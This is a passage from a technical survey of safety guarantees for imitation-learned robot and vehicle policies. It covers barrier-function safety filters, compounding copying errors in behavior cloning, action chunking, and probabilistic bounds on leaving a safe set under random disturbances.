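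They tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and the reference policy drove straight toward the goal. In the other, the reference policy drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four corners. The table compares the barrier filter with two alternatives, each at the threshold that gave the fewest collisions. An action-density filter allows only actions that are probable under the behavior-cloning model, and an ensemble filter allows only actions whose results several learned models agree on. Intervention is the sum of the squared changes to the policy's actions.

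| Filter | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Action density | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

In the room, a violation means touching the obstacle or leaving the permitted area. The barrier filter had the fewest violations and changed the policy's actions much less than the action-density filter did. This is evidence for looking ahead rather than applying a density threshold one step at a time. The action-density filter had the advantage of using the true state instead of images. But it let the policy's original action through if none of 200 sampled actions passed the threshold, which made the comparison less fair.

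In the corridor, 1.6% of a 50-second run is still about 0.8 seconds against a wall. Castañeda and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee invariance for any set, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at separate points. They have no equivalent of Robey and colleagues' Lipschitz argument, so nothing limits h between those points.

### An "execution guarantee" for robot policies

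*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, May 2026) presents a method meant to provide an execution guarantee for policies that control a robot arm from camera images. A policy has this guarantee on a set of states if it achieves its "maximum attainable task success rate" when it starts there. A policy whose maximum success rate is 60% can therefore have the guarantee and still fail in 40% of runs.

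The set consists of robot hand positions from which the camera can see the goal and the policy can recognize it. To find them, the researchers slightly change the demonstrated positions, generate the image the camera would see from each new position, and pass it through the policy's image network. They then measure how far the network's output is from its outputs for the demonstrations. If the robot approaches the edge of this set, a quadratic program corrects its motion.

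Ahmed and colleagues prove invariance by assuming that the robot is fully actuated, meaning that it can move in any direction at any time. It then always has an action that points back into the set, whatever the set's shape. The assumption is plausible for a slow arm whose motors closely follow velocity commands. If the braking car were fully actuated, it could stop instantly, and every state short of the wall would be viable.

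Staying in the set also doesn't ensure success. A policy can recognize a piece of candy and still fail to grasp it, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model whether a grasp is feasible. Yet the formal guarantee is that a robot that stays in the set will eventually reach its goal, which is a much stronger claim than that it will achieve the policy's best success rate.

In the experiments, a real robot arm had to pick up candy and drop it into a bin. Across two policies and scenes with and without clutter, the correction raised success rates from 50–70% to 82–87%. When the researchers disturbed the arm or added unfamiliar objects, the corrected policies still succeeded in 79–84% of runs. These are large improvements, but even the best rate leaves 13 failures in 100 runs. The corrected policies also exceeded the supposed maximum, which the researchers had based on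 the best uncorrected runs.

The constraint printed in the paper has the wrong sign. With the action as the velocity, the standard barrier inequality is ∇h·a ≥ −αh, which limits how fast h can fall. The paper's equation and algorithm both have ∇h·a ≤ αh, which limits how fast h can rise. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the printed constraint forbids moving inward and allows moving outward, which contradicts the paper's statement of Nagumo's condition. The improved success rates suggest a misprint rather than an error in the robot's software, but a filter built from the printed formula couldn't bring the robot back into the safe set.

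The definition of h is also inconsistent. The main text says h is negative outside the set, but the appendix defines h as the product of a visibility score and a recognition score. Neither score can be negative, so every state satisfies h ≥ 0. To exclude any states, the method would have to subtract a positive threshold from the product, and the size of the set would depend on that threshold.

### Treating the learner's own states as unsafe

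In July 2026, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, proposed another source of unsafe examples. Their method builds on adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's while the learner tries to make the two indistinguishable. They give the first network the form of a barrier inequality in discrete time:

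q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)).

Training raises q for the expert's steps and lowers it for the learner's. It also pushes h above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the learner's. The method needs the expert's states but not the expert's actions. However, the learner has to practice, which it did in simulation in these experiments.

Early in training, the labels make sense because the learner often drives into walls. As the learner improves, more of the states it visits are safe, but they are still labeled unsafe. If it matched the expert perfectly, every state would be labeled both safe and unsafe.

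The researchers trained small robot cars in simulation with obstacles in random positions and then tested them on real hardware. Each method had 20 trials across four arrangements of obstacles:

| Method | Barrier form | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | No | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learned policy | Yes | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Planner | No | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner | Yes | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

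The barrier form eliminated collisions in these trials, but the learned policy almost never reached its goal. Only the planner, which used the barrier function to compare possible paths, was both safe and fairly useful. Twenty trials without a collision are also limited evidence, since a true collision rate of 14% would still produce no collisions in twenty trials about 5% of the time.

Vishwakarma and colleagues don't prove that the learned set is invariant. They warn that the method can forbid safe behavior if the expert demonstrated only a few of the possible strategies.

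### When the correction leads away from the data

A quadratic program chooses the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal, with distance measured in units such as meters per second. It doesn't account for how well the policy will perform afterwards. A robot arm that moves sideways to avoid a person's hand may end up in a position that no demonstration contains. The policy's next proposal is then less reliable, even though the filter kept the arm away from the hand.

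Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by letting the filter change only the robot's speed along its intended path. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the software turns them into a smooth trajectory. At every safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, the filter checks a plan to follow this trajectory a little further and then brake to a stop on the same path. It compares the space the robot could occupy with all the places the person could reach in that time. If the plan is safe, the robot carries out the first part. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping plan that passed the check.

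The safety proof uses induction, like Rosolia and Borrelli's, since the robot always has a verified way to stop. It assumes known limits on the person's speed and acceleration, on measurement errors and sensor delay, and on how far the robot strays from its planned trajectory. On the real robot, the policy receives camera images and joint angles but no explicit velocities, so slowing down doesn't by itself create an unfamiliar input.

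In one test, a real robot arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. The arm completed the task in 80% of 30 runs with path-consistent braking and in 43% with a barrier-function filter. Without a filter it succeeded in 77%, but every run violated the safety rule. Plots of the arm's movements show that the barrier filter often pushed it outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering.

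The difference was even larger in three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle. The average success rate was 4% with the barrier filter and 69% or 72% with path-consistent braking, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact. The same trajectory software without safety interventions averaged 70%. Part of the advantage of path-consistent braking came from planning a smooth trajectory through several actions at once. When it handled each action separately, its average success rate was only 41% or 44%.

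These experiments used an existing collision-avoidance barrier function, not one learned from the demonstrations. A function like that of Castañeda and colleagues might avoid some of these failures because it would treat the unfamiliar positions themselves as unsafe, but Römer and colleagues didn't test one.

A policy can fail at its task safely, because a barrier filter can still keep the arm away from the person. But the filter protects only against the dangers that h represents. If h covers only the person's hand, the arm can still knock over a glass.

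When braking along the path, the robot stops if an obstacle stays in the way and waits until the policy proposes another route. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work. The method also works only where stopping is safe, which it usually is for a robot arm but not for a car on a railroad crossing. And because the method can only brake, it has to start braking while there is still room to stop, even if the robot could avoid the obstacle later by swerving.

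## How small copying errors grow over time

Without a safety filter, an agent that imitates a demonstrator relies on accurate copying to stay safe. No learner copies perfectly, and a small mistake can take it to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the next mistake may be larger. How quickly these mistakes add up depends on whether the actions are discrete, such as "roll" or "brake", or continuous, such as a braking strength. It also depends on whether the system itself dampens or enlarges deviations.

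### Discrete actions

Suppose that in the states the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a different action with probability at most ε per step. Imagine that both drive identical cars from the same starting state and that the same chance events affect both cars. As long as they have chosen the same actions, they are in the same state. Their first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the demonstrator visited, so over T steps the probability of any disagreement is at most Tε. Runs without a disagreement are identical, which gives

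P(learner fails) ≤ P(demonstrator fails) + Tε.

This is called a coupling argument. It needs the error rate only in the demonstrator's states, which engineers can measure on recordings held back from training. With ε = 0.0001 and ten decisions a second, copying adds at most 6 percentage points to the failure probability over a minute. Over an hour the bound is 360%, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%. Keeping the bound below one percentage point for an hour would require the learner to disagree with the demonstrator less than about once in 3.6 million steps.

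The total penalty can grow faster than this. If each step in trouble adds a penalty of up to 1, a mistake at step 1 can add T, a mistake at step 2 can add T − 1, and so on. The expected extra penalty is then at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about T²ε/2. With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 steps in trouble for a run of 100 steps and about 500 for a run of 1,000. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that growth with T² can occur in a system with only three states. A car that slides into a ditch and stays there, for example, adds to the penalty at every remaining step. If we count only whether a run fails, the penalty for the run is at most 1 and the linear bound applies.

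The usual way to avoid the quadratic growth is to collect more data interactively. In DAgger, the learner acts and the demonstrator says what she would have done in the states it reached. If she can recover from any single mistake with little extra loss, the total extra loss grows only linearly with T.

Foster and colleagues found that behavior cloning can often do as well without this interaction. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and multiplies it by T. Because the steps of a run depend on each other, n recorded runs guarantee a per-step rate no better than about log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. Foster and colleagues instead bound the difference between whole runs. If training minimizes the average of −log π(a|s), the added failure probability is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ, however long the runs are. With a million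 policies, 95% confidence and 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.17%, up to a constant factor.

The result requires a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. If her actions vary, the general bound is roughly the square root, about 4% in this example. The learner must also use one rule for all time steps and be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

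The last requirement is not met for the driver behind the truck, who reacts to brake lights that the log omits. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies learners that see less than their expert and finds that their errors do compound over time. It suggests that a learner's inability to represent the expert's behavior may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

### Continuous actions and incremental stability

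If the demonstrator brakes at 3.1 m/s², a learner that brakes at 3.1001 m/s² counts as disagreeing with her. With continuous actions, ε is practically 1, so the coupling bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the right action depends smoothly on a single number. A learner given n exact samples can get within about 1/n of the right action, but has zero probability of matching it exactly.

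We therefore have to measure the size of the copying error and ask how the system responds to it. A system is incrementally stable if two runs with slightly different actions stay close together and the effect of each difference fades. In the strong version that Simchowitz and colleagues use, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states s and s′ and actions a and a′, satisfy

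‖s_{t+1} − s′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k)‖a_k − a′_k‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to t. C limits how far an action difference can move the state, and ρ is the share of the effect that remains after each further step.

To apply this to copying, we treat the demonstrator's policy as part of the system. The learner's action is then the demonstrator's action in the same state plus a copying error. If both start in the same state and the copying error never exceeds ε, the distance between their runs is at most

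Cε(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Cε/(1 − ρ).

With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.2. If the demonstrator always keeps a margin of more than 0.2, the learner never leaves the viability kernel.

Suppose instead that deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and that each step adds another 0.01. The deviation exceeds 0.2 after 12 steps and reaches about 1,400 after 100. Reducing the error added at each step to a tenth only lets the learner stay within 0.2 for 31 steps instead of 11. In the stable system, the same reduction would cut the necessary margin to a tenth.

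Without correction, the braking car falls between these cases. A constant braking error of 0.1 m/s² shifts its position by 0.2 meters after two seconds and by 5 meters after ten, because the shift grows with the square of the time. A driver watching the wall would notice and brake a little harder, so we included the demonstrator's corrections in the system.

The formula requires ε to hold in the states the learner visits, but held-back recordings measure the error only in the demonstrator's states. Suppose the copying error is 0.01 on her path and rises by up to 0.025 per unit of distance from it. At a distance of 0.4 the error can be 0.02, and the formula gives 2 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.4, so the learner stays within 0.4 of her path. If the error can rise by 0.05 or more per unit of distance, no distance satisfies the formula, and it no longer guarantees that the learner stays near her path. The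 learner therefore has to copy how the demonstrator would respond to small deviations, even if the recordings contain no such deviations.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a small copying error on the recordings doesn't guarantee a small error when the learner acts, even if the system is incrementally stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. This is because the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics.

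Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the data. Each has two state variables, x and y, and an action a that changes x directly. With one choice of their parameter, the next value of x is

- 1.4x + 0.6y + a in system 1, and
- −0.9x + 0.6y + a in system 2.

Both systems are stable when the agent takes no action. In system 1, x would grow by 40% per step on its own, but a positive x lowers y, and a lower y pulls x back down.

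Each system has its own demonstrator, and both demonstrators include −0.6y in their action to cancel the effect of y. Near the resting point, every recorded state has x = 0, so the recordings don't show how either demonstrator responds to x. A learner that copies what it sees uses a = kx − 0.6y and has to guess k. The next x is then (1.4 + k)x in system 1 and (−0.9 + k)x in system 2. Demonstrator 1 uses k = −1.4 and demonstrator 2 uses k = 0.9. Each choice brings x to zero in one step in that demonstrator's own system, but multiplies the size of x by 2.3 at every step in the other. The best compromise, k = −0.25, still makes the size of x grow by 15% per step in both systems, or more than a millionfold in 100 steps.

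The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, but then it wouldn't be copying the demonstrators' response to y. The first deviation in x comes from another region of states, where the right action is a complicated function that the learner can only estimate.

In the full theorem, the error in operation after T steps is at least about 1.05ᵀ times the smallest achievable error on the recordings, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the learner's policy may bend. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, provided the resulting policy is "simple", meaning that it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state.

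More complicated policies can avoid this problem. One that alternates between k = −1.4 and k = 0.9 brings x to zero within two steps in either system. Another could use x's response to its last action to identify which system it is in.

If a system may be unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, no learning method can prevent exponential error growth in every case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every learner, however complicated, some system in a certain family makes errors grow as 2ᵀ over T steps. An error of one in a million then grows to about 1 after 20 steps. This is a worst case, and the proof needs many state variables, about 30 for 20 steps. It also assumes the dynamics are unknown. An engineer who knows them can restrict the learner to policies that keep the system stable.

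Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable but difficult system. As ordinary behavior cloning trained longer, its error on held-back recordings fell while its error in operation rose. Purely random actions caused larger deviations at first but did better than every learned policy in the long run, because the stable system kept damping their effects. Policies based on diffusion models, whose randomness can vary with the state, did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and better still when they carried out four or eight actions at a time.

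Rounding continuous actions to a finite list makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding is itself a copying error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the total performance lost to rounding grows no faster than T² if the system is incrementally stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Equal bins limit how far rounding can move any action, but a learned list of typical actions can have a tiny average error on the recordings and still send the agent far off course, because a slight change in state can switch it to a very different action.

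### Carrying out several actions before looking again

In action chunking, a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the states in between. This may help in cases like the two-system example, where the harm came from responding to x at every step, because an agent that responds less often relies more on the system's own stability.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking can prevent copying errors from growing exponentially. The true system must be incrementally stable without feedback, and the policy's actions must not change too quickly with the state. The chunks must also match the actions of some policy that stabilizes an imagined system, whose dynamics need not be accurate. If the chunks are long enough, the error in operation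 is at most the error on the recordings times a constant that does not depend on T.

To see what "long enough" means, suppose that two runs of the learner are a distance δ apart when a chunk begins. If the real and imagined systems have the same C and ρ, and the policy's action changes by at most L per unit of distance, then after ℓ steps the runs are at most

(Cρ^ℓ + ℓLC²ρ^(ℓ−1)) · δ

apart. With C = 2, L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this guarantees that they are closer together after a chunk of 6 steps. With ρ = 0.9, it takes 52. Zhang and colleagues describe the necessary lengths as small, since they grow only with the logarithm of C and L, but at ten steps a second, 52 steps mean driving for five seconds without looking. The theorem allows this because nothing unexpected happens in a deterministic system. On a real road, even a half-second chunk at 10 m/s covers 5 meters, and a pedestrian may step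 out in that time.

The benchmark results are consistent with the stability condition. In Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences but carrying out only the first action helped much less. The policy in this task outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, so the system the policy controls is stable. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely reduced performance there.

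But stability may not be the main reason chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. It also tests a policy that picks the delay at random at each step. The table gives each method's success rate in percent at its best chunk length or delay.

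| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can (moving a can) | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations help because the learner had strayed less when it made them. They prove that in smooth deterministic systems, even unstable ones, a one-step policy's error can grow by a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps. Executing actions in chunks of k steps, or acting on observations that are k steps old, limits this factor to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, still far too large for a safety guarantee. Demonstrators also behave in ways that the current state doesn't explain. For example, they pause after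 reaching a drawer handle, and a policy that uses only the current state has no record of how long it has already waited.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, consider such habits more important than growing errors. In a simulated furniture task, they trained policies on a scripted demonstrator whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. With 100 demonstrations, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, but with 200 or more, it was best to observe the scene again after every action. When they added pauses and repeated movements to the script, carrying out more actions at a time became useful again. Policies with a longer memory didn't need to do this. With 1,000 demonstrations, they succeeded in 93.2% of runs while carrying out fewer than four actions at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with a short memory.

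The stability that the chunking theorem requires is also hard to find in practice. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) simulated twelve manipulation tasks, changed a single action by about the policy's typical error, and followed the deviation for 24 steps. When the remaining actions stayed the same, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states in any test and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the test. In the rest, it changed less than twofold or the measurement was too uncertain to tell. Some of those states could still be stable, since a deviation that shrinks by 2% per step loses only 38% in 24 steps. But at that rate (ρ = 0.98), the margin in our example would be 1.0 instead of 0.2. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

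### Recordings that show corrections

The learner in the two-system example fails because no recording shows what the demonstrator does when x isn't zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the recorded states are spread out enough. They assume that, from the second step on, the demonstrator's states have a probability density that changes gradually within some convex region, and that she is rarely near the edge of that region or outside it. They also assume that she keeps the system incrementally stable, although it may be unstable without her. Finally, the demonstrator's and learner's policies must both be smooth, and the error on the recordings must already be small.

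The error in operation then grows only linearly with T, but the bound contains the factor C²/(1 − ρ)², which is 400 for C = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Over 100 steps, the bound is at least 40,000 times the error on the recordings, so the theorem shows how errors scale but doesn't provide a usable margin.

Careful demonstrators rarely produce such varied data by themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the machine carries them out. If she steers straight and the noise turns the wheel slightly to the left, the car drifts and she corrects it, so the recording shows a correction. (Engineers can also aim the disturbances at dangerous states instead of choosing them at random.)

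The log has to record the action the demonstrator intended, not the noisy one, or the learner copies the noise. In HalfCheetah, with noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones improved performance. Some runs also have to be free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the demonstrator's normal path, and a learner trained only on them may copy her badly there.

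Zhang and colleagues prove that when half the runs are noisy and half are clean, the error in operation is at most a constant times T/σ² times the error on this mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. The system must be incrementally stable under the demonstrator's control, though it may be unstable without her. The dynamics and both policies must be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Unlike the theorem on spread-out data, this one doesn't require recordings of deviations in every direction. The noise moves the state furthest in the directions where action errors have the largest effect, so the learner gets the most information about those directions.

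In simulated running tasks, adding noise once, before training, worked about as well as DAgger, which needs the demonstrator again after each round. But the noise also reduces the demonstrator's own margin. By the formula above, noise of up to 0.05 per step can move her as far as 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1.0 from her usual path, five times the margin that the learner's copying error required. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the demonstrator is driving near a wall.

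### From trajectory error to the risk of failure

Zhang and colleagues measure the error in operation, or trajectory error J, as the expected sum of the errors at each step of a run. The error at each step is the squared distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's states plus the squared difference between their actions, capped at 1. Suppose the demonstrator always stays at least a distance m inside the viability kernel, where m is at most 1. A learner that leaves the kernel then adds at least m² to the sum, so the probability that it leaves is at most J/m². With a margin of 0.2, J must be at most 0.0004 to guarantee a risk of no more than 1%. At J = 0.04, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

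J is an average over starting states, so a risk of 1% could mean that the learner always fails from one start in a hundred. J also doesn't distinguish the direction of an error. If a car has to stop just before a wall, stopping 2 meters too early gives the same position error as stopping 2 meters too late, but only the late stop causes a crash. The theorems on exponential growth therefore show that a learner can stray far from the demonstrator, but not that it will crash. The robot benchmarks measure task completion, and an arm can fail to hang up a tool without hitting anything. Most of these results also assume deterministic dynamics, in which chance adds no further deviations.

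Copying errors can still grow under a support limit. If a support estimate allows every action within 0.01 of a demonstrated one, the agent can make an error of 0.01 at every step without violating the limit. Whether this is safe depends on the system's stability and on how much margin the demonstrator left. If a driver going 10 m/s starts full braking 10 meters from a wall and needs all 10 meters to stop, a learner that brakes even slightly less will hit the wall.

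## What randomness in the environment does to the guarantee

Even an agent that copies its demonstrator perfectly can reach states that aren't in the data if chance affects what happens next, because the log contains only the outcomes that occurred. Suppose full braking slows a car by 5 m/s² in 19 stops out of 20, but by only 4 m/s² in the other because of loose gravel. A driver who brakes fully from 10 m/s, 11 meters from a wall, usually stops with a meter to spare. On gravel she would need 12.5 meters and would hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s. A log of ten stops has a 60% chance of containing no stop on gravel. Every state-action pair in that log passes the pruning test, but an agent that copies them exactly still crashes in one approach out of 20.

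*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists random dynamics among the reasons agents end up in unfamiliar states. Even when an agent takes a familiar action in a familiar state, random dynamics, wind or a person bumping into the machine can move it to a state outside the data.

### Disturbances with a known limit

A disturbance w is an influence on the next state that the agent doesn't control, so the dynamics become s′ = f(s, a, w). If engineers know a set W that contains every possible disturbance, they can restore the guarantee by strengthening the condition. A set K of state-action pairs is robustly invariant if, for every pair (s, a) in K and every w in W, the next state f(s, a, w) is not a failure and appears in some pair in K. The induction proof for deterministic systems then works as before, because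 every step ends in a covered state whichever disturbance in W occurs.

If full braking can be as weak as 4 m/s², the car can be sure of stopping only if v² ≤ 8d. At 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 meters instead of 10. Reachability analysis includes the disturbance as an opponent:

V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) ).

The agent picks its action first, and the recursion then assumes the worst disturbance for that action.

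Engineers can't establish robust invariance from a log alone, because the log would have to contain every possible next state, and continuous disturbances can produce infinitely many. They need another source for the disturbance set W. They also need to know what the demonstrator would have done in states she could have reached but didn't.

### Robust safe sets from recorded runs

Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, solve this problem for linear systems with a known W. In the deterministic version of their method, the states of past successful runs formed a safe set. With disturbances, a controller that returns to a recorded state and repeats the recorded action may reach a state that is neither recorded nor safe. The robust method therefore stores every state that the controller's plans could have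 reached:

1. Start with a small region around the goal where a known controller can hold the system against every disturbance in W.
2. At each step of a run, find a plan that brings the system into this region within N steps, whatever the disturbances. The plan specifies how to react to each disturbance.
3. Add every state that the plan could pass through to the safe set, along with all weighted averages of these states. Plans in the next run only have to end in the enlarged set.

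Averaging works for the same reason as in the deterministic version. A disturbance w shifts every next state in the average by the same amount. Each shifted state lies in the safe set for every w in W, so their average does too.

Rosolia and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object whose position and velocity each changed randomly by up to 0.1 per step. Over 12 runs, the safe set grew until it reached the limits on position and velocity. The stored actions then brought the object to the goal region in all 1,000 tests that started from random states in the set.

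Long plans require much more computation. With four extreme disturbances, each recorded step adds 21 states for N = 3 and about 350,000 for N = 10. The method also needs the controller's complete plans. A recording of a human driver shows how she reacted to the gusts that occurred, but not how she would have reacted to others.

In *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) replace the exact calculation with simulations. They run the controller many times with random disturbances and build the safe set from the states it reaches. This set isn't invariant, because a new run can go slightly further than all the earlier ones. In their test, about 3.6% of new states were outside a set built from 100 runs, and about 0.3% outside one built from 1,000.

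A simple argument gives similar numbers. If we measure one variable in R old runs and one new run, all independent, each run has a 1/(R + 1) chance of having the highest value and the same chance of having the lowest. The new run therefore falls outside the old range with probability 2/(R + 1), which is about 2% for 100 old runs and 0.2% for 1,000.

Once the agent leaves the set, it has no stored way to continue, although leaving is not itself a crash. If the agent had an independent 0.3% chance of leaving at each step, it would leave within 100 steps in 26% of runs.

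### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which gives even very large disturbances a small positive probability, so no bounded set W contains every disturbance. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a system with such noise will leave any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever. Eventually, a disturbance is large enough to push the system out in a single step.

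If the probability of leaving the set is 0.0001 at each step, the system leaves within 10,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. If the probability varies from state to state but is never below 0.0001, 63% is a lower bound. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a more general theorem for proving lower bounds on the probability of leaving.

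This argument assumes that the noise acts everywhere in the set. Variation in braking, for example, doesn't affect a parked car, so it can't push the car into the wall.

### Bounding the risk over a limited time

Over a limited number of steps, engineers can bound the risk with a function B that is large where the system is in danger. B must be nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set. From any state inside the set, its expected value must rise by at most c in one step. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the resulting bound for a run that starts in s₀:

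P(exit within T steps) ≤ B(s₀) + cT.

To prove this, we stop each run when it leaves the set and keep B at its value at that moment. The expected value of B still rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(s₀) + cT. B is at least 1 in runs that have left the set and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of having left.

For example, suppose a car must stay within 1 meter of the center of its lane and starts 10 centimeters off center. At each step, a gust of wind shifts it left or right by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 3.2 millimeters. If x is the distance from the center in meters, we can use B = x², so B(s₀) = 0.01. Even if the car never steers back, the expected value of x² rises each step only by the variance of the gusts, so c = 0.00001. For T = 1,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%.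 After 99,000 steps, or two hours and 45 minutes at ten steps a second, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The bound has to hold for every kind of gust with this variance. The air might be still except for a gust in one step out of 100,000 that moves the car a meter. A car that starts in the center then has a 0.995% chance of leaving its lane within 1,000 steps, close to the bound of 1%. If no gust can move the car by more than a centimeter, the risk is much lower. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses Freedman's inequality, which takes the largest possible step into account. For the car that starts 10 centimeters off center, the inequality gives a risk below one in ten trillion over 1,000 steps.

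Cosner and colleagues object that the linear bound ignores how strongly a controller pulls the system back toward safety. They use a barrier function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and never exceeds M. If the expected next value of h is at least αh(s) + δ, with α between 0 and 1 and δ ≥ 0, their bound is

P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − (h(s₀)/M) · (α + δ/M)ᵀ.

If the car in the lane halves its distance from the center at each step before the gust arrives, h = 1 − x² gives a bound of 1 − 0.99 · 0.99999ᵀ. The bound is still about 2% after 1,000 steps, but 63% instead of 100% after 99,000 steps.

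A safety filter that relies on such a bound has to average h over the possible next states, because evaluating h at the average next state can make the situation look safer than it is. If a car brakes at 5 m/s² and its next speed is equally likely to be 9 or 11 m/s, it will need 8.1 or 12.1 meters to stop. The average of those distances is 10.1 meters, but a filter that used the average speed would calculate 10 meters.

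Engineers can also choose a maximum acceptable failure probability first, then design a controller that keeps the probability below it. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) does this using bounds of this kind.

### Learning a probabilistic viability kernel

If noise can cause a failure from any state, no policy is certain to avoid failure forever, so the viability kernel is empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a state viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, a state is outside this kernel if even the best policy fails from there in 2% of runs. A state can also count as viable because T is too short to include the failure. The car 8 meters from the wall at 10 m/s doesn't hit it until 1.1 seconds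 later, so it counts as viable for a horizon of one second.

The Dyna-SAuR method learns a model of the dynamics from an initial dataset and trains a safety filter inside that model. The filter earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the state is safe and the model's uncertainty is low. If either condition fails, the simulated run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The agent then practices in the real environment with the filter on. The new data lower the model's uncertainty in more states, which allows a less restrictive filter in the next round.

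If Q is the expected discounted reward of the filter, the expected time until one of the conditions fails is at least

log_γ( (1 − Q(1 − γ))/2 ).

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible Q is 100, and a Q of 95 guarantees an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps. But a policy that fails immediately in 5% of runs and never fails in the others also has a Q of 95. A long expected time to failure therefore doesn't rule out a high risk of failure in the next step.

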